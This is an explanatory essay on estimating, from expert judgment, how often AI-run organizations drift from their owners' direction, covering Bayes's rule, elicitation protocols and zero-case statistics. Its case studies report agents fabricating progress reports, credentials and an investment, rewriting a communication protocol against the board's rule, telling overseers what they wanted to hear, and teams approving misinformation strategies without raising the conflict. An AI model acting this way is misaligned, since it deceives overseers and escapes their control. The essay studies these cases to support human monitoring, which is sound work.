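# Eliciting prior probabilities of drift in AI-run organizations from structured expert judgment

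## Why an alarm for drift needs a prior probability

An AI-run organization is a firm, a public agency or a unit inside one where AI agents in different roles make most of the operating decisions. An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Drift is a lasting departure of such an organization's conduct from what the humans entitled to direct it, such as its owners or board, have asked for or would approve. Those humans can set an alarm to go off when signs of drift grow strong. But what they should conclude from an alarm depends partly on how common drift is among similar organizations. Nobody has been able to count the cases, and the usual alternative is to ask experts.

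*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a small AI-run organization. The journalist, Evan Ratliff, founded HurumoAI as an experiment. He was chief executive alongside an agent, and other agents ran technology, sales and personnel. Their main job was to produce an app. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours planning one, until he shut them down. He had not wanted this, but it was not drift because it did not last. The agents' false reports were more serious. The chief technology officer, an agent, once announced a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place, and such inventions stayed in the agents' memory as facts. It would have been drift if the agents had steered the company by invented progress for a year without Ratliff noticing, but he did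 notice, and estimated that about a tenth of what they told him was made up.

An AI-run organization can drift without a plot or a badly behaved model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which teams of agents followed the developer's guidelines less closely than a single agent running on the same model. Checking the agents one at a time is therefore no substitute for monitoring the organization.

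### Indicators, false alarms and misses

An indicator is a measurable sign that is more common in drifted organizations than in sound ones. At a company like Ratliff's, one indicator could be the share of progress reports for which an outside checker finds no work was done. Sound organizations will also produce a few such reports because agents make mistakes, so someone has to choose how high the share must be to start an investigation.

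Any alarm level allows two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm in a sound organization. It leads to an investigation and, if it happens often, makes people less willing to respond to the next alarm. A miss is the absence of an alarm in an organization that has drifted, which lets the drift continue. Lowering the level produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better indicator.

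Suppose, as an invented example, that an alarm goes off in 80% of drifted organizations and 4% of sound ones. An alarm is then 20 times as probable if an organization has drifted than if it has not, and this ratio is called the alarm's likelihood ratio. The chance that an organization has drifted, given an alarm, also depends on how many sound and drifted organizations there are. It is not necessarily 96%, because the 4% is the share of sound organizations that set off the alarm, not the share of alarms that come from sound organizations.

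### Bayes's rule in odds form

The prior is the probability that an organization has drifted, before anyone reads its indicators. The posterior is the same probability afterwards. Bayes's rule connects them, most simply when both take the form of odds: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

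posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

It follows quickly from the definition of conditional probability. Reading the vertical bar as "given",

P(drifted | alarm) = P(alarm | drifted) × P(drifted) / P(alarm)

P(sound | alarm) = P(alarm | sound) × P(sound) / P(alarm)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(alarm) and leaves the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds. This form is useful because it separates the likelihood ratio from the prior. Engineers can try to estimate the likelihood ratio in tests because it is a property of the indicator, but working on the indicator can't provide the prior, which is a property of the population of organizations.

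To see how much this matters, suppose three groups of experts have estimated the base rate of drift, meaning the share of a defined group of organizations that drift in a defined period. The median estimate of how many of 1,000 AI-run organizations drift in a year is 5 among auditors, 50 among organizational scholars, and 200 among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. The panel and its numbers are invented, as are the alarm's 80% and 4%. If an organization was sound a year ago and the investigator knows nothing else about it, the yearly base rate serves as the prior.

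The auditors' figure gives prior odds of 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Multiplying by the alarm's likelihood ratio of 20 gives 20 to 199, a probability of about 9%. The result is the same if we count organizations. Of 1,000 organizations, 5 have drifted, and 4 of those set off the alarm. About 40 of the 995 that have not drifted, or 4%, also set it off, so about 4 in 44 alarms are real.

| Invented group | Drifted per 1,000 | Prior odds | Real alarms | False alarms | Probability of drift after an alarm | Probability of drift after silence |
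|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5 | 1 to 199 | 4 | about 40 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Organizational scholars | 50 | 1 to 19 | 40 | 38 | 51% | 1% |
| Alignment researchers | 200 | 1 to 4 | 160 | 32 | 83% | 5% |

In this invented example, all three groups see the same alarm and agree about how reliable it is. The auditors should still expect ten false alarms for every real one, and might sensibly first check whether the indicator has malfunctioned. The alignment researchers should expect five alarms in six to be real. Neither group is reasoning badly. The absence of an alarm is just as open to interpretation. After a year without one, the alignment researchers still put the chance of drift at 5%, the same as the scholars' prior.

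More evidence makes the prior matter less, up to a point. If a second alarm of equal quality goes off and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 400, which raises the invented auditors' probability of drift to 67% and the alignment researchers' to 99%. But independence is a strong assumption. Two indicators that both draw on records written by the same agents may well fail together, in which case the second alarm adds little evidence to the first.

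If a report gives only the likelihood ratio, whoever must act on it has to assume a prior. Given the consequences of an investigation and of a miss, a manager who investigates after every alarm is acting as if drift were fairly common, and one who ignores the first few is acting as if it were fairly rare, even if nobody has written down a probability.

### Why nobody can count the prior

An insurer can estimate the prior probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but drift has no confirmed cases to count. AI-run organizations are also few and new, so even a complete register of them would cover only a short period.

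A count of known cases would also be hard to trust. The agents in an AI-run organization write most of its records, so an organization that has drifted may look sound on paper. The problem is worse for researchers who study loss of control, a more extreme outcome in which people can no longer correct an AI system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) relies on contained simulations for its validation, because a real event would become fully observable only after containment had failed. Drift is milder, and an audit may find it in time, but the number of cases found will depend on how hard people looked as well as on how much drift there was.

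The closest real events involve agents, many of them in tests, rather than organizations that had permanently gone astray. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes incidents, disclosed by AI developers between May and September 2026, in which agents acted beyond the limits their operators had approved. In the technical literature, "drift" also usually refers to single agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximize profit in a 30-step simulation and pressured them to do otherwise. Nearly all the models held to the goal, but some abandoned it when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. Something similar could happen when one agent hands work to another inside a firm, but a simulation of this kind cannot provide a rate per organization per year.

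None of this makes the prior low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available tests and rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak, but attributed this rating to the immature science of evaluation rather than to a low risk. A shortage of evidence about drift likewise shouldn't be taken to mean that drift is unlikely.

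### What expert elicitation is

Expert elicitation obtains probabilities from people with relevant knowledge when data are too sparse to provide them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI for that reason. The paper describes how an analyst treats the experts' probabilities as degrees of belief, uses them as the prior in Bayes's rule, and updates them as evidence arrives. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists elicitation among the techniques for assessing risks that have not yet occurred. It notes that people in nuclear safety and aircraft flight control often use such techniques, and that AI risk assessors had not yet widely adopted them.

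Structured elicitation differs from averaging a few specialists' guesses partly because it follows a written protocol, which sets in advance what the experts will read, what they will answer and when they may talk to each other. The Delphi method is the classic example. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) summarizes its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. The experts answer, see what the others said without knowing who said it, and answer again. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with the most eminent person on the panel.

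A structured method also makes experts put numbers on their uncertainty, since one person may use "unlikely" for a chance of 1 in 5 and another for 1 in 1,000. Experts need to give a range as well, because a single number does not show how unsure they are. An auditor might answer "5 per 1,000, but perhaps anything from 1 to 60" instead of just "5". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to study how much language models add to certain risks, and each expert gave a best guess with a confidence interval. The interval expresses the expert's uncertainty about the quantity, not how much the quantity itself varies from case to case.

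The analyst then needs to choose a rule for combining the answers before seeing them. Otherwise, the analyst can too easily find reasons to discount an expert whose answer is inconvenient. The rule may be as simple as an equal-weight average. Some methods also test the experts. The best known of these, Roger Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts who did well on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

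A prior probability elicited from people who have never seen a case of drift is still a guess. Touzet and colleagues warn against giving numbers undue weight because they look precise. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts, where events rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. Both warnings are fair, but a manager facing an alarm already relies on some kind of guess, and one with a stated range and a recorded justification can at least be corrected.

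### The missing elicitation

As of December 2026, there is no known published elicitation of the base rate of drift in AI-run organizations. The closest exercise is in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), which presents an economic model of firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to tasks the owners never authorized. To find plausible values for the model, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, about an imaginary economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. Their central estimates of the share of capacity that agents would divert ranged from 1% to 6.5%.

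An investigator needs the probability that a given firm has drifted, which the average share of capacity diverted by agents does not provide. An average of 2% could mean that every firm loses a little, or that 20 firms in 1,000 lose all their capacity and the rest lose none. An alarm should be interpreted differently in each case. The respondents were also language models, not human experts, and they disagreed about what they were estimating. Some had in mind agents that manipulate tests within a firm, while others had in mind actions that affect systems shared between firms. Pinter kept each answer under the definition its respondent used.

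Researchers have asked human experts about subjects other than drift. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected forecasts on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, among other subjects. These forecasts give little basis for estimating whether 5 or 200 organizations in 1,000 will drift.

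Anyone trying to fill the gap has to decide what to ask, because "how common is drift?" is at least as easy to misunderstand as Pinter's question about diversion. They have to decide whom to believe, although events have not yet proved any expert right or wrong about drift. On the neighbouring question of loss of control, Song and colleagues record opinions that range from implausible to likely within several years, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds that expert opinion varies greatly. They also have to work out how much the disagreement matters. The invented panel's answers differ by a factor of 40, but if all three groups would open an investigation on the same evidence, nobody needs to settle which of them is right.

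## What the experts are asked to estimate

A panel can estimate the base rate of drift only if its members have the same event in mind. Experts can interpret the definition of drift as "a lasting departure from human direction" in different ways. One might count every breach of a board's instructions, while another might count only companies that no one controls any longer. They could agree on all the facts and still give very different estimates.

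### The event

The count covers AI-run units as well as whole firms and agencies, because a large firm may hand one department to agents long before the whole company. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam already study such departments, where agents do all the work, including daily decisions and dealings with human colleagues. The analyst can avoid counting the same drift twice by treating each AI-run unit that answers directly to humans as one organization and ignoring any smaller AI-run units inside it.

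The humans entitled to direct an organization are those with formal authority over it: a firm's owners or board, the head of an agency, the managers to whom a unit reports. If they disagree among themselves, their formal decision counts. Disappointing customers, employees or regulators does not count as drift, even if they have good reason to complain. The developer of the underlying model is not entitled to direct the organization either, which matters when interpreting experiments that measure how well agents follow a developer's guidelines.

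The definition of drift needs thresholds for the size and duration of a departure, and any choice will be somewhat arbitrary. A departure could count as large enough if the humans in charge would have ordered a stop had they known about it. A minimum duration of 90 days would exclude most passing mistakes and still fit within a year. It would also mean that good monitoring lowers the rate of drift, because a departure corrected after a month would not count. The departure also has to begin during the year in question, in an organization that was sound at the start of that year, or old cases would inflate the yearly rate.

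These tests are best applied by hypothetical investigators who are independent of the owners and the developer, arrive afterwards, and have unlimited time and access to every record and person. No real audit is so thorough, but asking what real audits find would mix the frequency of drift with the skill of auditors, and the prior has to cover the cases that auditors miss. The investigators should ask what the humans in charge would have approved at the time, had they known the main facts. Otherwise owners could disown a profitable deception once it became public, or excuse a departure because it happened to make money.

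### What does not count

Several other kinds of trouble look like drift from outside but call for a different response. One is malfunction, a breakdown with no consistent direction. Rock-Torcivia reports that at HurumoAI, Evan Ratliff's startup, the agent in charge of personnel once sent a human intern 11 messages in a minute, asking "What's up?" and how the work was going. An engineer can fix that without examining the company's goals.

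Incompetence is harder to distinguish from drift, because in both cases the owners do not get what they wanted. An incompetent organization pursues the owners' goal badly, while a drifted one consistently pursues a different goal. To tell them apart, investigators can look for repeated choices that favour the same other goal, even after the records show that the owners' goal is suffering.

Experts will not always be able to tell whether an organization has drifted from its goal or misjudged how to reach it. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer to eliminate waste. In November, hungry customers were still walking out. The manager may have misjudged what would make money, or avoiding waste may have replaced making money as its goal. The second explanation is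 more likely if the manager's own records showed the lost sales and it kept the rule anyway.

Fraud by human owners, however serious, is not drift, because the organization is doing what its owners want. An approved change of strategy is not drift either, because it changes what the humans have asked for. But approval counts only if the humans knew the main facts. A board that backs a new plan because of sales figures its agents invented has not approved what the organization is really doing.

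Misconduct by a single agent becomes drift only when the organization's own conduct comes to depend on it. Ratliff's co-chief executive, an agent called Kyle, made up a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment in the company. If the other agents had spent months using the invented investment to court customers, against Ratliff's wishes, the company would have drifted. An organization can also drift when no agent in it does anything that looks like misconduct.

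### Teams that follow the guidelines less closely

Shen and colleagues ran experiments that show how this might happen. They gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model, which in most tests was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns who exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal for a client. In the other two, a project manager and several coding agents built software.

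In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The researchers modelled the consultancy tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had punished. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and minority communities, who often refinance or pay late fees. One software team had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

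A language model graded each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, defined here as adherence to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The single agent also received the list of roles and instructions to simulate the team's deliberations, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference. The teams scored higher on business value, but the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals earn a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, with an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Their ratings provide a check against lay opinion rather than expert opinion.

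Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and propose two causes. The first is the division of labour. A single agent sees the whole problem, but a manager splits the task into pieces, and any constraint the manager does not write into a piece tends to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those that only searched the web or projected revenues did not.

The other cause is poor coordination. When some agents in the consultancy objected, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections rarely reached the final proposal. In the software team, one agent proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The agent asked to review it had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. The gap did not depend strongly on the consultancy's size, hierarchy or connections,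 which the researchers varied across 90 versions.

None of this is drift, mainly because of the clause about whose direction counts. The researchers judged the teams against the developer's constitution, and the teams gave their clients more of what the clients had asked for. The bank's request came close to inviting a discriminatory plan. The duration clause would exclude the results anyway, because each run ended with one proposal or one program. It would be drift if the owners of a real consultancy had told it to stay within the law and its agents had sold such plans for 90 days. The study makes a route to drift plausible, but it cannot show how often organizations take that route, because the researchers chose tasks that would bring out the conflict.

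### A rewritten protocol

Sander Klous, a professor of AI and audit at the University of Amsterdam and a partner at the accountancy firm KPMG, set up a company that is closer to the target event. In *Zero Person Organizations*, Klous (2026) writes that agents served as its chief executive and heads of finance, technology, strategy and legal affairs, under a human supervisory board. The Dutch trade publication Accountancy Vanmorgen reports that Klous rejected the agents' first plan, which involved bitcoin. They then opened a web shop for T-shirts, mugs and canvases with AI-generated art.

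The company's rules allowed the chief executive to consult only the head of strategy. The agents decided that it was better to put legal questions to the legal officer, and rewrote the communication protocol to allow this. Klous regards this as a cardinal sin in any critical business process. The agents also told the supervisory board what they thought it wanted to hear. When the board asked the controller, another agent, what was going wrong in the company's processes, the controller made up examples.

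This case meets most of the criteria for drift. Agents in different roles ran the company, the humans entitled to direct it had set a rule, and the agents changed the rule without permission. The change seemed sensible, but that doesn't excuse it if the board would have stopped it, and Klous's reaction suggests that it would have. The remaining criterion is that the agents worked under the new protocol for 90 days. Accountancy Vanmorgen does not report how long the protocol stayed in force, so the case is not an established instance of drift.

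Klous later rebuilt the company. Its agents in executive roles had tended to "drift off and hallucinate" (quoted in KPMG, 2025), and sometimes ignored instructions or stopped working. "Drift" there describes a single agent losing track of its task, which counts here as malfunction. The new design uses what Klous calls an army of disposable agents, each with a small task in a process that the researchers have mapped in detail. The rebuilt company may no longer be an AI-run organization, because people have decided in advance much of what the earlier agents decided for themselves.

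### A shop that loses money

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Its owner, the startup Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

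Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the humans had led Luna to the decision.

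Andon Market falls outside the count because the definition of an AI-run organization requires agents in different roles. Luna makes most of the operating decisions and works alone, handling everything from hiring to pricing and suppliers, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes. If several agents shared this work, the shop would enter the count but would still not have drifted. Its losses are a result, not a form of conduct, and the forgotten policy was Luna's own, not one that Andon Labs had set. The leniency comes closest to drift, since a shop that closes whenever its staff want a day off is doing little to pursue profit. But the founders' researchers read Luna's messages and let the experiment continue, and the mandate was so loose that there was little to depart from.

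Even a case this public is hard to judge from outside because accounts of it conflict. Stan writes that Luna gave the late employee a series of warnings and arranged extra training. Entrepreneur reports that Luna's only response to 27 late arrivals by the staff was some version of "no worries". Investigators with the message logs could quickly establish how Luna responded.

### Why ask for a rate

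It is better to ask experts how many of 1,000 AI-run organizations, each run for a year, investigators would find to have drifted, because investigators could in principle count them. Asking for "the probability of drift" is ambiguous even when drift has been defined. An answer of 2% could mean the chance that a particular company drifts this year, the share of companies that ever drift, or the chance that drift happens anywhere at all.

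A question of this form also suits Cooke's classical model. Experts normally give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a continuous quantity, and the model scores them on how the true values fall among those percentiles. A version for the probabilities of discrete events exists, but it has "scarce applications" (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). It needs many more test questions, and Excalibur, the free software for the method, does not include it.

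A question about a single organization would mix uncertainty about the drift rate with chance. Suppose one expert is certain that 50 in 1,000 organizations drift each year, and another thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 100 in 1,000. Asked about one organization, both should answer 5%. But if investigators then find that this organization has drifted, the second expert should conclude that the rate is 100 in 1,000 and raise the estimate for the next organization to 10%, while the first should stay at 5%. More knowledge can reduce uncertainty about the rate, but even someone who knew the rate exactly could not tell from it whether a particular organization would drift.

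Chance also affects a count of 1,000. If the rate is exactly 5 per 1,000 and organizations drift independently, a batch of 1,000 will contain between 2 and 9 drifted ones about nine times in ten. Even an expert who was certain of the rate would have to give a range that wide. Asking instead for the average number per 1,000 among a very large number of organizations leaves only uncertainty about the rate. Averaging does not remove the effect of causes that many organizations share. For example, a faulty update to a popular model could make hundreds of them drift in the same year, and experts who take this possibility seriously should give a wider range.

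A second advantage of asking for an average is that the answer can be a fraction. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten healthy coral reefs to become diseased. The only whole number below that estimate is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero would imply a 1-in-20 chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased, which is impossible. An expert who thinks about one organization in 1,000 drifts has the same problem unless answers such as 0.2 are allowed.

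Hanea and Nane also warn against forcing experts to reason in unfamiliar terms. An auditor may think of one client in 200, which converts easily to 5 per 1,000. An alignment researcher may think in failures per task, which is harder to convert because most failures never spread through an organization and a few may spread very far. The analyst should work through the conversion with the researcher before asking for numbers.

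### Unstated conditions

Two experts who accept the same definition can still picture different organizations, such as ones built on different model generations. When Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents on the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap nearly vanished on the sepsis task but stayed at 0.14 on the news task, because teams and single agents improved by the same amount there. Teams built on two OpenAI models showed no general gap. If the question doesn't specify the model, an expert who remembers the earlier results and one who remembers the Opus 4.5 results may give very different rates without disagreeing about anything.

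An organization may also change models within a year. One of Andon Market's founders told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that they planned to replace Luna's model whenever a better one appeared. In August 2026, Stan named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna. Five days later, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8. The difference in models could affect conduct. According to The Star, when Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant.

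Assumptions about monitoring may matter even more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 organizations in 1,000 begin to depart from their owners' wishes in a year, and that close human supervision would correct 90 of them within 90 days. An expert who assumes such supervision will answer 10, while one who assumes none will answer 100. Auditors work with controls routinely, so they may well assume some that an alignment researcher leaves out.

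The solution is to write the conditions into the question, though each one narrows the range of organizations the estimate applies to. A drift rate for organizations with a yearly outside audit is of limited use to a manager whose company has none. For the one or two conditions that matter most, the analyst can ask the question twice, once with the condition and once without it.

### A model question

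A complete question might read:

> This question concerns firms, public agencies and units answering directly to humans in which two or more AI agents, in different roles, make most of the operating decisions. All of these organizations are sound on 1 January 2027. On that date their agents run on the most capable models on general sale, and they may switch to newer ones during the year. The humans entitled to direct each organization receive a monthly report written by its agents, and an outside auditor examines its records once a year, but nobody routinely reads the agents' messages. An organization drifts if, during 2027, its conduct begins to depart from what those humans have asked for or would approve, and the departure lasts at least 90 days and is serious enough that they would have ordered a stop had they known of it. Drift does not include poor results, breakdowns, misconduct by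 one agent that does not change the organization's conduct, or anything those humans ordered or knowingly accepted. Suppose that a very large number of such organizations operate throughout 2027, and that independent investigators with unlimited time and access later examine them all. On average, how many in every 1,000 would they find to have drifted? Please give three numbers, which need not be whole: a 5th percentile (you see a 5% chance that the true number is lower), a 50th percentile (you think the true number is as likely to be higher as lower) and a 95th percentile (you see a 5% chance that the true number is higher).

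Hanea and Nane strongly encourage a dry run, in which one or two specialists comment on the wording before the panel sees it. The cases above would be good ones to try the question on. If the specialists disagree about whether Klous's company would have drifted after 90 days under the new protocol, the question needs more work.

The prior for a single organization is the mean of the expert's distribution, which a long upper tail pulls above the 50th percentile, or median. Suppose an auditor answers 1, 5 and 60 per 1,000. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly between those numbers, as the classical model usually does, the mean is about 19 per 1,000, nearly four times the median.

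In the invented panel introduced earlier, the median estimates are 5 for auditors, 50 for organizational scholars and 200 for alignment researchers. In this example, all three groups answer the model question as written, including its conditions, so they disagree about organizations rather than about what the question means. For simplicity, calculations with these figures treat each median as if it were the known rate. Both the numbers and their assignment to the groups are invented. No survey shows that auditors expect less drift than alignment researchers do, and a real panel might reverse the order.

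## What zero confirmed cases and human organizations can tell

Before asking experts how likely drift is, an analyst can work out what the existing record implies. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence, because hardly anyone has inspected an AI-run organization, but it counts against the highest estimates. Human organizations have a much longer record, though it is less clear how far that record applies to AI-run ones.

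### The rule of three

Suppose investigators examine n organization-years, meaning one organization observed for one year, n times over, and find no drift. If the yearly rate of drift is p and organizations drift independently, each organization-year is clean with probability 1 − p, and all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

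(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With 200 clean organization-years, an invented figure used throughout this section, the bound is 1.5%, or 15 per 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. With smaller samples, the rule gives too high a bound. For five clean organization-years it gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%. The real number of thoroughly inspected organization-years may well be closer to 5 than to 200.

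A low count of cases does not make the bound a good estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent that radiologists gave to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The bound is 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. The result therefore could not show that the new agent was even as safe as the old one.

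Finding zero cases is also stronger evidence against high rates than against low ones. In the invented panel, 14 organization-years without a confirmed case would bring the bound below the alignment researchers' 200 per 1,000. It would take 59 to bring it below the organizational scholars' 50, and about 600 to bring it below the auditors' 5.

### Cases that investigators miss

The calculation so far assumes that investigators find every drifted organization they examine, but they may miss some. Similarly, when a country claims that its cattle are free of a disease, veterinarians have to allow for tests that miss infected animals. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this by multiplying the rate p by the detection probability d, the chance that a test finds an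 infection that is present. The chance of a clean record becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 3/(nd). If investigators find only one drifted organization in three, 200 clean organization-years give a bound of 4.5% instead of 1.5%.

The formula allows for missed cases but not for false positives. Veterinarians justify this by following up each positive result until they confirm or reject it, and anyone who reports a confirmed case of drift should have done the same.

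Nobody has measured the detection probability for drift, and one in three is an estimate for corporate fraud, explained below. Tests of AI agents suggest a wide range. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examined four settings, from video games to the automatic scaling of computing services, and found that the agents' own checks missed between 50% and 84% of failures. A general monitor missed between 2% and 60%, but it raised many false alarms. In one game, only 36% of its alarms on changed versions corresponded to a real failure. If detection rates for drift covered the same range, the bound from 200 clean organization-years could range from 1.5% to about 9%.

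### Updating the invented panel

An upper bound leaves out what the experts believed beforehand. To include those beliefs, the analyst needs a distribution for each expert's uncertainty about the rate, and the beta distribution is convenient. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Winkler and colleagues explain that it is equivalent to having already seen *a* cases in *a* + *b* observations. If investigators then find *r* cases in *n* organization-years, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

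Suppose the invented panel's alignment researchers start with a Beta(1, 4) prior, with a mean of 20%, and its auditors start with Beta(0.5, 99.5), with a mean of 0.5%. These means are the panel's figures of 200 and 5 per 1,000, which were originally medians. After 200 fully inspected organization-years with no drift found, the researchers hold Beta(1, 204), with a mean of 0.49%, and the auditors hold Beta(0.5, 299.5), with a mean of 0.17%. The ratio between the two groups' means has fallen from 40 to about 3.

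When detection is imperfect, each clean organization-year multiplies the prior by 1 − pd instead of 1 − p. The posterior is no longer a beta distribution, but its mean is easy to compute numerically.

| Invented evidence from 200 organization-years | Alignment researchers' mean | Auditors' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 20% | 0.5% | 40-fold |
| No cases, all drift detected | 0.49% | 0.17% | 2.9-fold |
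| No cases, one in three detected | 1.4% | 0.30% | 4.7-fold |
| One case, all drift detected | 0.98% | 0.50% | 2.0-fold |
| One case, one in three detected | 2.8% | 0.90% | 3.2-fold |

One confirmed case would double the alignment researchers' mean and return the auditors' mean to its original value. The press would probably report it as proof that drift is common, but the researchers' mean would still be far below their original 20%. Similarly, according to *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European guide to monitoring animal diseases, officials can conclude with a stated confidence that a disease is rarer than some threshold if every test is negative, but one positive test does not show that it is more common than that. The first real case of drift may also come from a journalist or a lawsuit, with no count of how many inspected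 organizations were sound, and then this calculation would not apply.

The gap shrinks so much mainly because the invented alignment researchers are very unsure. Their Beta(1, 4) prior is worth only five observations, so 200 new ones far outweigh it. If they held Beta(20, 80) instead, their mean would still be 20%, but they would be 90% sure that the rate was between about 14% and 27%. After 200 clean organization-years, their mean would be 6.7%, still 40 times the auditors' figure. How fast a clean record brings experts' estimates together therefore depends on how wide their ranges are, which is another reason to ask for percentiles and not just a best guess.

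Winkler and colleagues show that a prior meant to express ignorance is a poor substitute for expert judgment when there are no cases, because the usual candidates disagree. After 200 clean organization-years, Beta(1, 1) gives a mean of 0.5%, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.25%, and Beta(0, 0) gives zero. The first two also start with half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, which would be 0.2% here. This is reasonable for a quick comparison but uses none of the experts' knowledge.

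Whichever distribution the analyst uses, its mean belongs in Bayes's rule, not its upper bound. Smith, who co-wrote the paper on zero numerators, had a newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that Casey had the disorder came to 1.8%. With the mean of a distribution based on medical advice, it came to 5.3%. The bound was higher than the mean, so it made the disorder look less likely. Using the bound as the prior for drift has the opposite effect and makes drift look more likely. If the invented alarm with a likelihood ratio of 20 goes off, a prior of 1.5% gives a 23% chance of drift, while the alignment researchers' updated mean of 0.49% gives 9%.

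### When organizations change

These calculations treat past organizations as a fair sample of future ones. That assumption fails if new models behave differently or if owners give their agents more autonomy. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. In its example, the assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon adds little, because it doesn't show whether the seasons are comparable.

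If the same exchange rate held for AI-run organizations, 200 clean organization-years on older models would count as 24, and the upper bound would rise to about 12%. The invented means would be 3.4% and 0.4%, still more than eightfold apart. Even this rate may give the older evidence too much weight, because the car's software stays the same in the example, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 90% confident that agents with more autonomy will drift no more often. But new models may be better behaved, in which case the old bound would still hold.

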